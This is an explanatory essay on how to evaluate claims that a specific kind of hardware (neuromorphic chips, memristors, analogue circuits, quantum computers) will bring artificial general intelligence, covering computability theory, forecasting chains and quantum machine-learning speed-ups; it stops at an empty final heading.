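# Predictions that a particular kind of hardware will produce artificial general intelligence, and how to judge them

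## What a claim about hardware and AI asserts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do about the full range of cognitive tasks people can do. Older texts call it "real", "true" or "genuine" AI. Since the late 1950s, scientists, engineers and journalists have repeatedly predicted that a particular kind of hardware would produce it. The predictions were first about machines that imitated nerve cells, and later about parallel computers, brain-like chips and quantum processors. They are hard to judge, partly because one sentence can contain several different claims. *The Brain of a New Machine* (Versace and Chandler, 2010), a magazine article about a chip with a new kind of memory, reported a decades-old suspicion among researchers that "real artificial intelligence can't be done on traditional hardware".

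Read strictly, this means that no conventional computer will ever have general intelligence, no matter how large it is or how well people program it. A milder reading is that a conventional computer could do the job but would need so much space and electricity that nobody would build it. Versace and Chandler take the milder view two pages later, where they grant that a true AI could "hypothetically run on conventional hardware", only very inefficiently. They also promise, though not in the quoted sentence, that the new technology will lead to true AI. A philosopher might take the same sentence to mean that a conventional computer could behave intelligently without understanding or feeling anything. Evidence against one of these four claims may not count against the other three.

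### The terms

A loose definition of AGI does the most harm, because a forecaster who can move the target cannot lose. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, complain that the criteria shift whenever machines master something that once seemed to require human intellect. Their own definition sets the bar at a well-educated adult: an AI counts as AGI if it has at least that person's breadth of mental skills and is at least as good at them. They turn this into a score by adapting tests of human ability in ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, working memory and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. (Both models have since had successors.)

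That definition doesn't include cost. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses a much harder target, taken from the essay contest it was written for: AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. It sets the ceiling at $25 an hour, including robot bodies. A machine as intelligent as a person that cost far more than that to run would meet only the first definition. So the choice of definition can change which hardware claim is at issue. Cheaper chips may be necessary to meet the second definition but are only helpful for the first.

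Hardware architecture is the arrangement of a machine's processing, memory and connections. In the von Neumann architecture, the usual layout for computers, the processor and memory are separate, and a channel of fixed capacity carries data between them. The brain stores and processes information in the same place. Versace and Chandler write that when a von Neumann machine simulates a brain, a signal has to travel 2 to 10 centimetres from the processor to main memory to change the state of one synapse (the junction between two nerve cells), and a single rat neuron can have 8,000 synapses.

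A graphics processor (GPU) is a chip that does many simple arithmetic operations at once. Engineers designed it for images and now use it for neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting a great many internal numbers. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a study of competition between states over AI, treats GPUs as one kind of "accelerator", alongside chips designed for narrower purposes. A neuromorphic chip imitates neurons and synapses in its circuits, and often passes a signal only when something changes. It appeals to engineers because it could use little energy. James (2020) points out in *The Why, What and How of Artificial General Intelligence Chip Development* that the brain runs on about 20 watts. A memristor is a two-terminal device whose resistance depends on past voltage and persists without power, much as a synapse keeps its strength. Depending on the material, the stored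 state decays over hours or centuries.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of FLOP performed per second. Training means setting a model's internal numbers from data, and inference means running the finished model. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, so a machine that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a million seconds, about twelve days, performs 10^21 FLOP. A chip can be good at inference and poor at training. James, who favours brain-like hardware, lists drifting resistance levels, device failures and few stable states among the faults of memristive circuits, and concludes that these make real-time learning on them difficult. A claim about "AI hardware" should therefore specify whether the hardware is for training, inference or both.

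### Four claims and what would refute them

Call the favoured hardware X. A necessity claim is that nobody can build AGI without X. A sufficiency claim is that once X exists, AGI will follow with little else needed. Neither implies the other. Brain-like chips might be necessary, but the hardest work, developing the methods, could still remain. They might also be sufficient without being necessary, if ordinary chips would work too. A speed-up claim is that X makes AGI arrive sooner or cost less. A consciousness claim is that only X can have experiences, whatever other machines can do.

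| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Necessity: no AGI without X | Someone builds AGI on other hardware |
| Sufficiency: X brings AGI | People build X as specified, the promised time passes, and no AGI follows |
| Speed-up: X makes AGI sooner or cheaper | On the same tasks, other hardware improves as fast and costs no more |
| Consciousness: only X can have experiences | No test of behaviour could; it would take a well-supported theory of which physical systems have experiences |

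Only an AGI that works without X would conclusively refute the claim that X is necessary for AGI, so until an AGI exists, the evidence is indirect. If proponents of X named abilities that conventional machines would never have, and conventional machines then acquired them, the claim has lost much of its support.

Proving a necessity claim is even harder. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that to show a technology won't happen, one has to rule out every possible configuration of it, including those nobody has yet imagined. Their example is a 1920 New York Times editorial that held spaceflight was impossible because nothing can push against a vacuum. The writer had Newton's laws right but hadn't considered that a rocket can push against the propellant it expels. The argument that conventional machines can't produce AGI because data moves too slowly between processor and memory has the same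 kind of gap. It shows that simulating a brain synapse by synapse is very inefficient on such machines, but it would also have to show that there is no other way to get AGI.

Sufficiency claims are usually too vague to refute. If a forecaster doesn't specify X and give a date, they can always answer that the chip was too small or the wait too short. Speed-up claims are the most modest and the easiest to test, but X has to be compared with the ordinary chips available when it is ready, which will have improved in the meantime.

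The reasons given for stronger claims also tend to support only speed-up claims. James complains that engineers see the AI chip in an "accelerator or speed role" and overlook it as "the primary building block for general intelligence". Yet James says software alone won't do because it falls short on physical compactness and energy efficiency. Those are good reasons to want a better chip, but they concern the resources a system uses, not whether it can be generally intelligent.

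### The links in a hardware prediction

A prediction that X will bring AGI needs at least five things to be true:

1. The device works reliably.
2. Manufacturers can make it in volume at a tolerable price.
3. A whole machine built from it delivers the promised physical gain in speed, energy or size.
4. The gain falls on the operations that the important AI methods use.
5. The gain yields general ability.

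The third link is easy to overlook. In the digital neural-network chips that James surveys, the artificial neurons take up only about 10% of the area, and memory and control circuits fill the rest. Making those neurons ten times smaller would shrink the chip by only about 9%. On the fifth link, Versace and Chandler offer a warning that applies to their own field. By 2007 a thumbnail-sized processor had the processing power of Deep Blue, the 1.4-ton machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet in their view this growth in computing power had brought AI no closer. They concluded that architecture was the missing piece, but someone else could conclude from the same evidence that hardware was the wrong place to look.

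Suppose, with invented numbers, that the device works with probability 0.8. Given that it works, the chance of volume production is 0.7; given both, the chance of the promised gain is 0.7; given all three, the chance that it suits the methods is 0.5; and given all four, the chance that general ability follows is 0.3. The probability of the whole chain is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.06.

None of the five probabilities looks especially low, but their product is low enough to almost rule the claim out. The problem with this method is that anyone can make a proposition look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, because people are reluctant to give any single step a probability near 1.

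One of two separate errors to look for is leaving out alternative routes. If the chip doesn't suit today's methods, somebody may invent methods that do suit it. If that has a probability of 0.2 and the last link's probability stays at 0.3, the total rises from about 6% to 7%.

The other error distorts the result more in this example. Every number after the first should be the probability of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded, but people tend to keep their original doubts when they estimate it. If the device works, sells by the million and delivers its promised gain, its designers have been right three times where a sceptic expected trouble. Programmers will also have good reason to adapt their methods to it. Raising the four later numbers to 0.85, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.5 to allow for this gives a product of about 22%.

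The estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders is a real chain of this kind. Its ten steps, which include 16% for getting the cost of inference below $25 an hour and 46% for a massive expansion of chip and power production, multiply to 0.4%. They acknowledge that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they name both errors but deny making either. They argue that their steps are generic enough to cover many routes, except for the assumption, which they defend at length, that any such AGI by 2043 will almost certainly run on semiconductor transistors. They also say that their probabilities are conditional. In their world on track to AGI, companies build chip factories far faster than now, and wars are more likely.

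That is a fair defence, but the inputs are still uncertain. The 16% rests on a guess that there is an 80% chance AGI will need between one ten-thousandth and 10,000 times the computation they attribute to a brain. Doubling the 16% would double the answer, to 0.8%. The ten steps would need a geometric mean of about 79% for the answer to pass 10%. Multiplying the estimates does little to settle a disagreement about whether an average that high is plausible.

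Enthusiasts can use the same trick in reverse. If they list six exotic technologies, give each a 10% chance of producing AGI, and treat them as independent, they get a 47% chance that at least one succeeds. Combining the six estimates doesn't make any of them better founded. And if all six technologies face the same obstacle, such as a lack of suitable methods, they will mostly fail together.

A chain is more useful as a checklist, because it shows which link a piece of evidence bears on. A working prototype supports the first link but has no bearing on the fifth.

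### Putting a prediction into a form that can fail

Many hardware predictions are too vague to analyze with such a chain. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, offer a method for clarifying them. They count every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sort predictions into four types. Timelines and outcome predictions give dates for milestones, such as "AGI will run on neuromorphic chips by 2040". Scenarios are conditional statements, such as "if computers reach the capacity of a brain, AGI will follow". Plans are conditional on somebody carrying them out, such as a plan to scan a human brain and simulate the scan on a computer. Issues and metastatements are claims about obstacles or about the field as a whole, including claims of impossibility.

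Most necessity claims belong to this last type, and sufficiency claims are scenarios or plans. A claim's type matters because it determines what would show the claim to be wrong. A timeline is wrong if its date passes without the predicted result, but a scenario is untested until its condition is met.

The next step after sorting is to extract the falsifiable part of the claim, which is sometimes very small. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of Bruce Edmonds, who used a mathematical result to argue that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. In practice, this leaves room for a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it rules out almost nothing, even though it sounds like a proof that AI is impossible.

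In other cases, an argument that seems to make no prediction implies one. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room, following written instructions that let him give good Chinese answers. Searle concluded in 1980 that a computer running such a program would understand no more than the man does. He put no limit on how well the program could perform, so no performance can refute his conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues draw a prediction from the intuition behind the argument, which is that brains understand and formal programs don't. They imagine two teams racing to build a machine that can pass for human in conversation. The teams differ only in that one programs a standard computer and the other builds with brain-like components. If simulating understanding is harder for a machine that lacks it, the second team is more likely to succeed. In 2014, they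 thought it was too early to judge.

The extracted prediction is close to a speed-up claim for brain-like hardware and no longer concerns understanding, so Searle could keep his whole argument even if the second team lost. Armstrong and colleagues accept that authors may disown predictions others extract from their work. They ask only for the most reasonable falsifiable version, and warn against exaggerating an opponent's claim while narrowing one's own.

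The next step is to find the unstated assumptions. They can include ones the predictor never consciously held, on their account, because the purpose is to find where people really disagree. The 2010 sentence about traditional hardware has at least two. One is that general intelligence has to work roughly as a brain does, synapse by synapse. The other concerns what "traditional" includes. If a large cluster of GPUs counts as traditional, as it does in that article, then an AGI running on GPUs would refute the strict reading of the claim. If it doesn't count, the claim is much weaker than it sounds.

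Forecasts that extend a trend need a different check because they often come without stated causes. Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, does well on this test. It is hard to imagine a recent history in which technological civilisation continued but the trend broke, except perhaps one without free markets. A forecast that depends on a single device does worse, since one cancelled programme or unstable material could make it fail.

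They also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is work that can be done with enough effort and money, and people can predict it fairly well. Insight needs an idea that nobody has had yet, and forecasting it is like forecasting when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture unproven since the nineteenth century. Making a working device in volume is mostly grind. Getting from a faster or more efficient machine to general ability may need insight, so even an accurate hardware roadmap can be a poor guide to the date of AGI. Most forecasts from Moore's law assume that no such insight is needed.

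## What the theory of computation allows hardware to change

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works through a calculation as a clerk with pencil and paper would. It has a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A table of rules determines, from the current state and the symbol on the square, what the machine prints or erases, how it moves the tape, and which state it enters next. Turing showed that one such machine, called a universal machine, can do the work of any other by reading a coded copy of that machine's table from its own tape and carrying out each step.

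*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives a small example of a machine that a table can describe completely. A wheel turns a third of the way round every second unless a lever holds it, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. With three wheel positions and two lever positions, the table needs six entries. A computer that stores the table can predict when the lamp will light without having a wheel. The same is true of any machine with a finite number of distinct states, if the computer has enough memory. Turing concluded that, "considerations of speed apart", new computing processes do not require new machines.

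Turing used this against a claim of his own day, that it was significant that computers and nervous systems both run on electricity. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century but never finished, would have used wheels and cards. It would have been about 100 times slower than the Manchester computer of Turing's day, but with enough storage it could have run the same programs. Turing argued that electricity therefore can't be of theoretical importance, and that it matters in practice because it carries signals fast.

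### Whether intelligent behaviour is computable

Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church each proposed the thesis, now called the Church–Turing thesis, that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person can do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Logicians accept it largely because every serious attempt to define such calculation has picked out the same set of functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis*, this evidence concerns only what people can compute by rote, so it doesn't follow that no machine of any kind could compute more, though many writers take the thesis to mean this.

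A different thesis, named after the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram, is more relevant to the hardware debate. It holds that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. That would include brains, but nobody has settled whether the thesis is true. In 1980 the logician Robin Gandy proved a narrower result, that a Turing machine can compute any function computed by a machine built from discrete parts, as long as the parts can't be arbitrarily small and signals can't travel arbitrarily fast. This includes massively parallel machines, so parallelism can save them time but can't let them compute new functions. Some asynchronous designs, whose parts don't keep time with a common clock, fall outside Gandy's assumptions, though that alone doesn't let them compute anything more.

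None of this proves that the mind is a computer. *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (Piccinini, 2007) examines the best-known attempts to derive that claim from the Church–Turing thesis, finds them unsound, and treats the claim as an empirical hypothesis. The argument about hardware is therefore conditional. If intelligent behaviour is computable, an ordinary computer with enough memory and the right program can produce it, and new classical (non-quantum) hardware changes only the time, energy and cost.

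A person's behaviour in a test of limited length is computable. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) supposes that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one of them decides that the other is conscious. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length and, beside each, what a particular person would say next. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it would be finite, so the person's replies are computable. If anything prevents computers from passing for people in such a test, it must be the resources required.

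A sceptic could still claim that every program able to pass, like the table, needs time, memory or program length that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson thinks this claim is not trivially false, but he knows of no compelling evidence for it and doubts that mathematicians could currently prove it even if it were true. He credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with a variant, in which an efficient program exists but finding it takes exponential effort. Faster chips would help little with that search. If each extra bit of program length doubles the search, a machine 1,000 times faster can search programs only about ten bits longer in the same time.

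### What a slowdown costs

The extended Church–Turing thesis adds a claim about efficiency. In the form that the computer scientist Andrew Yao gave it in 2003, if a device computes a function in time T, a Turing machine can compute it in time T^k, where k is a fixed number that depends on the problem. Computer scientists call this growth polynomial and usually count it as efficient. Unlike the original thesis, this one depends on the laws of physics and could turn out to be false. Quantum computers compute exactly the same functions as ordinary machines, but they are the main challenge to the extended thesis because they have polynomial methods for some problems where none is known for ordinary machines.

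The slowdown when one machine imitates another varies a great deal. Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, showed that in their model a machine with a built-in program and one that reads its program from memory differ in speed by at most a constant factor. The arrangement of memory can matter more. According to *Relations Among Complexity Measures*, a machine with one-dimensional tapes can imitate n steps of a machine with k-dimensional storage in time proportional to at most n^(2 − 1/k). For storage laid out on a flat sheet, that is n^1.5. Ignoring constants, a million steps could become a billion, a 1,000-fold slowdown, and a billion steps could slow down about 32,000-fold.

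As an invented example of what a factor of 1,000 means in practice, suppose an AI system runs on a special chip, and an ordinary chip costs the same per hour but takes 1,000 times as long to do the same work.

| Task | Special chip | Ordinary chip |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Catch a falling cup | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Check a proof | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
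| Train the model | 30 days | 82 years |
| Do a fixed amount of office work | $1 | $1,000 |

The ordinary chip computes everything the special chip does, and it might be good enough for checking proofs. But it is too slow to catch the cup, and taking 82 years to produce a model is impractical. If the office work is what a person does in an hour, the special chip costs well under the $25-an-hour ceiling in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition of AGI, while the ordinary chip costs 40 times that ceiling. A thousand ordinary chips running in parallel might restore the speed where the work divides neatly, but they wouldn't reduce the cost. If each drew 20 watts, as a brain does, together they would draw 20 kilowatts.

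So a result about what is possible in principle leaves open claims that special hardware is faster, and even claims that it is necessary in practice. If k is 2, a task that takes the special machine 10^15 steps would take an ordinary machine 10^30. If both machines do 10^15 steps a second, the first finishes in one second and the second in about 32 million years. The extended thesis permits this gap because squaring is polynomial. But a fixed 1,000-fold speed advantage may not last. If ordinary chips doubled their speed every two years, they would catch up with today's special chip in about twenty years.

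Dewey (2014), in *Additively efficient universal computers*, thinks that even polynomial differences will disappear in the far future. Building on an idea of Deutsch's, he imagines a computer that includes a universal factory. To imitate another machine, it builds a copy and passes the problem to it, so the only overhead is building the copy once. He accepts that no present-day computer can do this. It is also an odd example of general-purpose hardware keeping up with a special chip, since the computer does so by manufacturing one.

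### Analogue machines and infinite precision

Turing's universality argument applies to machines with distinct states. An analogue circuit computes with continuous quantities such as voltages, and some researchers have argued that this lets it do things no Turing machine can. The mathematics behind the argument is sound. *Analog Computation Via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann, 1993) found that networks with a fixed number of artificial neurons have unbounded computational power given exponential time. In polynomial time, their power is limited but still exceeds that of Turing machines.

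What a recurrent neural network (one with feedback loops) can compute depends on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports that networks with whole-number weights can do no more than a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Networks whose weights are fractions can simulate any Turing machine. Only networks whose weights can be arbitrary real numbers, with digits that may go on forever without a pattern, can compute more than a Turing machine can.

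A neural network whose weights can be any real numbers can answer questions that no program can answer in general, because a weight can already contain the answers. Suppose all computer programs are listed in order, and the nth binary digit of one weight is 1 if the nth program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No Turing machine can work out all those digits, but a network with that weight can extract them one by one. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) shows precisely how real weights correspond to what computer scientists call advice, extra information that a machine is given and that depends only on the length of its input. An engineer would need to know the number before building it in, and would have to set the weight to within about one part in 10^301 to make its thousandth binary digit readable.

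Siegelmann's answer to the engineering objection is that nature may provide the extra computing power without anyone choosing the number. In *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit*, Siegelmann (1995) described a simple chaotic system with the same power and conjectured that it describes natural physical phenomena. *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from her research group, adds that the real number need not appear explicitly, since any process it affects may gain the power, and suggests that biological neurons may work this way.

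Noise is a much more serious difficulty. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that arbitrarily small amounts of analogue noise reduce these models to finite automata. Noise blurs neighbouring values into one another, so the machine can reliably tell apart only a finite number of states, and the distant digits that held the extra information are lost. All physical circuits are noisy, and so are neurons. The theorem therefore removes the grounds for claiming that analogue chips can compute things digital machines can't. Analogue chips can still be useful, since a digital computer with a fixed amount of memory is also, strictly, a finite automaton, and they may be faster or use less energy.

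Turing considered the objection that a digital machine can't imitate the nervous system because the nervous system is continuous. He replied that an interrogator who sees only the answers couldn't use this difference to tell them apart. A digital machine can imitate an imprecise analogue one by giving answers that vary in the same way. An experiment could also hardly prove that a device computes the uncomputable, because an ordinary computer could reproduce any finite record of its answers from a stored table.

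Physics may contain other exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposed computer that would use gravity's effect on the passage of time to decide which programs stop. It also describes a wave equation whose solutions a Turing machine can't approximate from certain starting conditions, though nobody knows whether those conditions can occur in nature. Neither example resembles any chip proposed as a route to AGI.

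### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose tried to show that human mathematical thought itself is not computable. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. A system is consistent if its rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel showed that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. In outline, the argument is:

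1. Suppose a computer program can establish everything that human mathematicians can. Its conclusions are then the theorems of some formal system, F.
2. If F is consistent, F can't prove that F is consistent.
3. Human mathematicians can see that F is consistent.
4. They can therefore establish something that the program can't, which contradicts the first step. So no such program exists.

The third step is the weak point, because Gödel's theorem shows only what follows if F is consistent. F would have to capture all human mathematical ability, and it is hard to see how anyone could inspect such a system and be sure that it contains no contradiction. Mathematicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, believed that a system was consistent when it was in fact contradictory. If people make mistakes, a program that matches them may make mistakes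 too, and then the theorem no longer applies to it. As Aaronson points out, a computer could also print "I believe that formal system F is consistent" and answer questions about its reasons. If that doesn't count because the computer lacks real understanding, the argument is no longer about what computers can do.

Turing gave a related reply in 1950, before Lucas and Penrose made their arguments. He granted that every machine has questions it can't answer correctly, but said nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He added that a person might catch one machine in an error, but not all machines at once.

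In a response to critics that Aaronson quotes, Penrose says he is not arguing that a computer cannot effectively simulate a mathematician's output, since it might produce the right answers by chance, however absurd the odds. Aaronson calls this a retreat from a test of performance to "murkier internal criteria". That seems right, and a claim about internal criteria gives no reason to expect conventional machines to fall short in performance.

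Even if Penrose's argument succeeded, it would be of little use to most people promoting a chip. It would rule out GPUs, digital brain-like chips and standard quantum computers, because all of them compute only what a Turing machine can. Penrose therefore looks for new physics. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that quantum states in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, collapse in a way that no computer can simulate.

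These quantum states would have to survive long enough to affect a neuron, but contact with their warm surroundings destroys them, a process called decoherence. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), calculated that decoherence in the brain would take between 10^-20 and 10^-13 seconds, whereas the processes that matter for thought take between 10^-3 and 10^-1 seconds. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules* (2002), objected that Tegmark had modelled something other than the Penrose–Hameroff proposal. Their corrected calculation gave 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, and they argued that shielding inside the cell could extend this to 10^-2 seconds or more.

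The corrected figure is still at least ten times too short, so the proposal depends on the shielding. Long-lived quantum states that obeyed ordinary quantum mechanics might make the brain faster at some tasks, but a Turing machine could still compute the results. To make thought uncomputable, the proposal also needs the conjecture about collapse.

### Claims about experience

Some objections to conventional hardware concern only what a machine experiences. Searle, whose Chinese room appeared above, holds that brains produce minds through their biological "causal powers", and that another material would need equivalent powers to do the same. Aaronson notes that if Searle's best friend turned out to have a microchip in place of a brain, Searle would conclude that the friend had never been a person. Simulating a brain would not be enough to produce a mind, just as simulating a storm does not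 make anyone wet, to use Searle's kind of comparison. But when he asks whether a digital computer can simulate the brain's operations, he answers that it obviously can, at least on a natural reading of the question.

The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch reach a similar conclusion from a theory of consciousness in *Consciousness: Here, There and Everywhere?* (2015). Their integrated information theory ties experience to how much the parts of a physical system constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. On this theory, experience depends on the physical wiring, whatever program is running. Each transistor in a conventional computer interacts directly with only a few others, so Tononi and Koch hold that the machine would experience almost nothing even if it faithfully simulated a human brain and behaved just as a person does. By the same theory, hardware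 with connections like the brain's could have much more experience than a conventional computer while behaving identically.

A GPU system that passed every test of general ability would therefore refute neither view, since both allow for such a machine, and it wouldn't support either one.

People go wrong when they use a claim about experience to predict performance. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in 1949 that no machine would equal the brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing asked what Jefferson would think of a machine that could also defend its choice of words under questioning, such as by explaining why "a winter's day" would be wrong in a love poem. Such a machine would refute Jefferson if he had predicted that none could do this. But if he would dismiss any performance, however good, his argument predicted nothing about machines'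 abilities.

Aaronson finds the same confusion in many later arguments against AI, which start from the claim that a machine couldn't really think and then list things it will never do. Each item on such a list needs its own argument that the ability depends on conscious experience. A chip maker who suggests that brain-like hardware will be more capable because it might be conscious needs such an argument too, and neither Searle nor Tononi and Koch supply one.

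## Quantum computers: proofs and early experiments

Quantum computers are the main exception to the rule that one machine can imitate another without becoming impractically slow, and some of their builders have predicted that they will bring AGI. Geordie Rose founded D-Wave, a Canadian company that brought the first commercial quantum computer to market in 2011. In *Building a Quantum Computer* (2013), an article adapted from a 2012 talk, he wrote that "perhaps in 10 or 15 years" the speaker on the stage would be "something that we created". *If Geordie Rose is Proven Right* (33rd Square, 2016) reports that he told a 2013 conference that intelligent machines would do anything humans can do by 2028, and that quantum computers would play a critical role in creating them.

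That date has not arrived, but 33rd Square, a technology blog, has already credited Rose with two correct predictions out of three. One was that D-Wave's computers would help find an Earth-like planet. The blog counted the discovery of Proxima b, which astronomers made by watching a star wobble, but didn't mention D-Wave playing any part in it. The other was that experiments would prove parallel universes exist, and the blog counted the detection of gravitational waves as that proof. Rose had told the audience that predictions are "what we want to happen, not what will happen".

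Peter Chapman, then chief executive of IonQ, another maker of quantum computers, came closer to claiming that AGI requires quantum hardware in a 2020 interview with VentureBeat, *IonQ CEO Peter Chapman on how quantum computing will change the future*. "It's likely Strong AI isn't classical, it's quantum mechanical as well," he said. (Strong AI here means AGI, and "classical" means not quantum.) He reasoned that the brain is an electrochemical machine, and that ordinary computers couldn't simulate the chemistry inside a neuron even after another million years of Moore's law. This supports his conclusion only if a machine has to simulate that chemistry to think, which he didn't argue. That assumption is a stricter version of the assumption that AGI has to work synapse by synapse.

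Chapman had also contributed to a forecast with a shorter deadline. A press report from the week of his appointment, reposted as the Lifeboat Foundation's *When Quantum Computing Meets AI*, said that quantum computing could begin to improve AI within about five years. Chapman's example was a digital assistant that fully understands its customers. By the end of that period, in 2025 at the latest, assistants had become much better at following a conversation, but their makers trained them on GPUs and similar chips.

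In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), the physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who runs Google's quantum computing laboratory, predict that by the time AI is a hundred years old "it will have morphed into Quantum AI". That would be 2056, counting from the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name. They argue that physics determines which operations a computer can perform, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the most powerful operations physics allows. The forecast doesn't mention AGI, and it could come true even if somebody had built AGI on GPUs decades earlier. They also suggest that consciousness may depend on quantum processes, but that is a claim about experience, not performance.

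Others in the industry claim only a speed-up. Niccolo de Masi, a later chief executive of IonQ, told The Korea Daily that AI will combine GPUs with quantum algorithms (*IonQ CEO says quantum computing will reshape AI and national security*). In a panel discussion reported in Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026), Burns Healy of Dell, which sells ordinary computers, described quantum processors as accelerators for a few narrow tasks.

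### Qubits, interference and simulation

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has two numbers called amplitudes, one for each value. A group of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, one for every string of n zeros and ones. Measuring the qubits produces one of those strings, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. If an engineer put every answer into the machine and measured immediately, the result would be a random answer, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and report the best.

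Quantum computers get their advantage from interference. Amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same result can cancel. One common operation, the Hadamard gate, turns a qubit at 0 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 for 0 and 1/√2 for 1, and a qubit at 1 into a superposition with amplitudes 1/√2 and −1/√2. After one Hadamard gate on a qubit at 0, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. After two, the routes that end at 1 contribute 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the routes that end at 0 contribute 1/2 and 1/2, so the measurement always gives 0. The designer of a quantum algorithm tries to make the routes to wrong answers cancel in the same way.

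An ordinary computer can do all of this arithmetic by storing the amplitudes and updating them. At 16 bytes per amplitude, 30 qubits take about 17 gigabytes, which a good desktop computer can hold, and 50 qubits take about 18 petabytes, a million times as much. A quantum computer's advantage is therefore speed, though an exponential gap in speed could make one necessary in practice. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take a conventional supercomputer trillions of years and a quantum computer hours. As evidence that no fast conventional method exists, they cite about fifty years of unsuccessful attempts to find one.

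People can't factor such numbers either, so a machine could have general intelligence without that ability. The best-supported exponential gains are for codebreaking and for simulating molecules and materials, tasks no human does unaided. Spiropulu and Neven are more convincing on what quantum computers could add to AI. For example, a quantum computer could calculate how electrons behave in a molecule more accurately than conventional methods can, and chemists could train ordinary AI models on the results. That would be a valuable improvement in AI's ability to do chemistry, but it wouldn't necessarily make AI general.

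### Speed-ups for machine learning

To help with general ability, a quantum computer would have to speed up learning or reasoning itself. The most widely applicable method is Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities that have no useful order. An ordinary computer checks about N/2 of them on average, and N in the worst case. Grover's algorithm starts with equal amplitudes for all N. Each round reverses the sign of the right answer's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which raises the right answer's amplitude by roughly 2/√N. After about 0.8√N rounds, or about 800 for a million possibilities, a measurement almost certainly gives the right answer.

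The HHL algorithm, named after Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd, promises much more. It solves systems of linear equations, which many statistical methods depend on. For N equations, its running time can grow with the logarithm of N, so doubling the number of equations adds only a fixed amount of time. Scott Aaronson has pointed out the conditions this depends on:

- The data have to get into the machine quickly. If someone must load a billion numbers one by one, that alone takes a billion steps, and the exponential gain is gone.
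- The user must need only a summary of the solution. HHL leaves the N answers as amplitudes, and reading them all takes at least about N runs.
- The equations have to be well behaved. Each should involve few unknowns, and small changes in the data must not cause large changes in the answer.

Many proposals meet the loading condition by assuming a quantum random access memory (QRAM), which would store the data and let a quantum computer look up many entries in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven describe an algorithm that uses one to train certain neural networks. They estimate that t passes over n examples take about t·n² steps with conventional training and about n + t·log n with the quantum method. For a trillion examples and 100 passes, that is 10^26 steps against 10^12, and nearly all of the quantum method's steps go to loading the data. They acknowledge that no one yet knows how to build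 an error-tolerant QRAM at a reasonable cost. Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues add in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) that the conventional processors needed to run a QRAM could often solve the problem by themselves.

Even a proven quantum speed-up can disappear if somebody finds a better conventional method. One well-known quantum algorithm predicted which products a customer would like from an enormous table of customers and products, and it appeared to be exponentially faster than any conventional method. In 2018 the computer scientist Ewin Tang found a conventional algorithm whose running time also grows only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size. Both algorithms assume that customers' tastes follow a small number of patterns. Tang gave the conventional computer access to the data comparable to what the quantum algorithm had assumed, including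 a way to pick entries at random with larger ones more likely. Much of the apparent gain had come from that assumption about access. The quantum algorithm keeps a polynomial advantage, but Zhao and colleagues note that researchers have found conventional replacements for many other quantum algorithms.

### When a quadratic gain pays off

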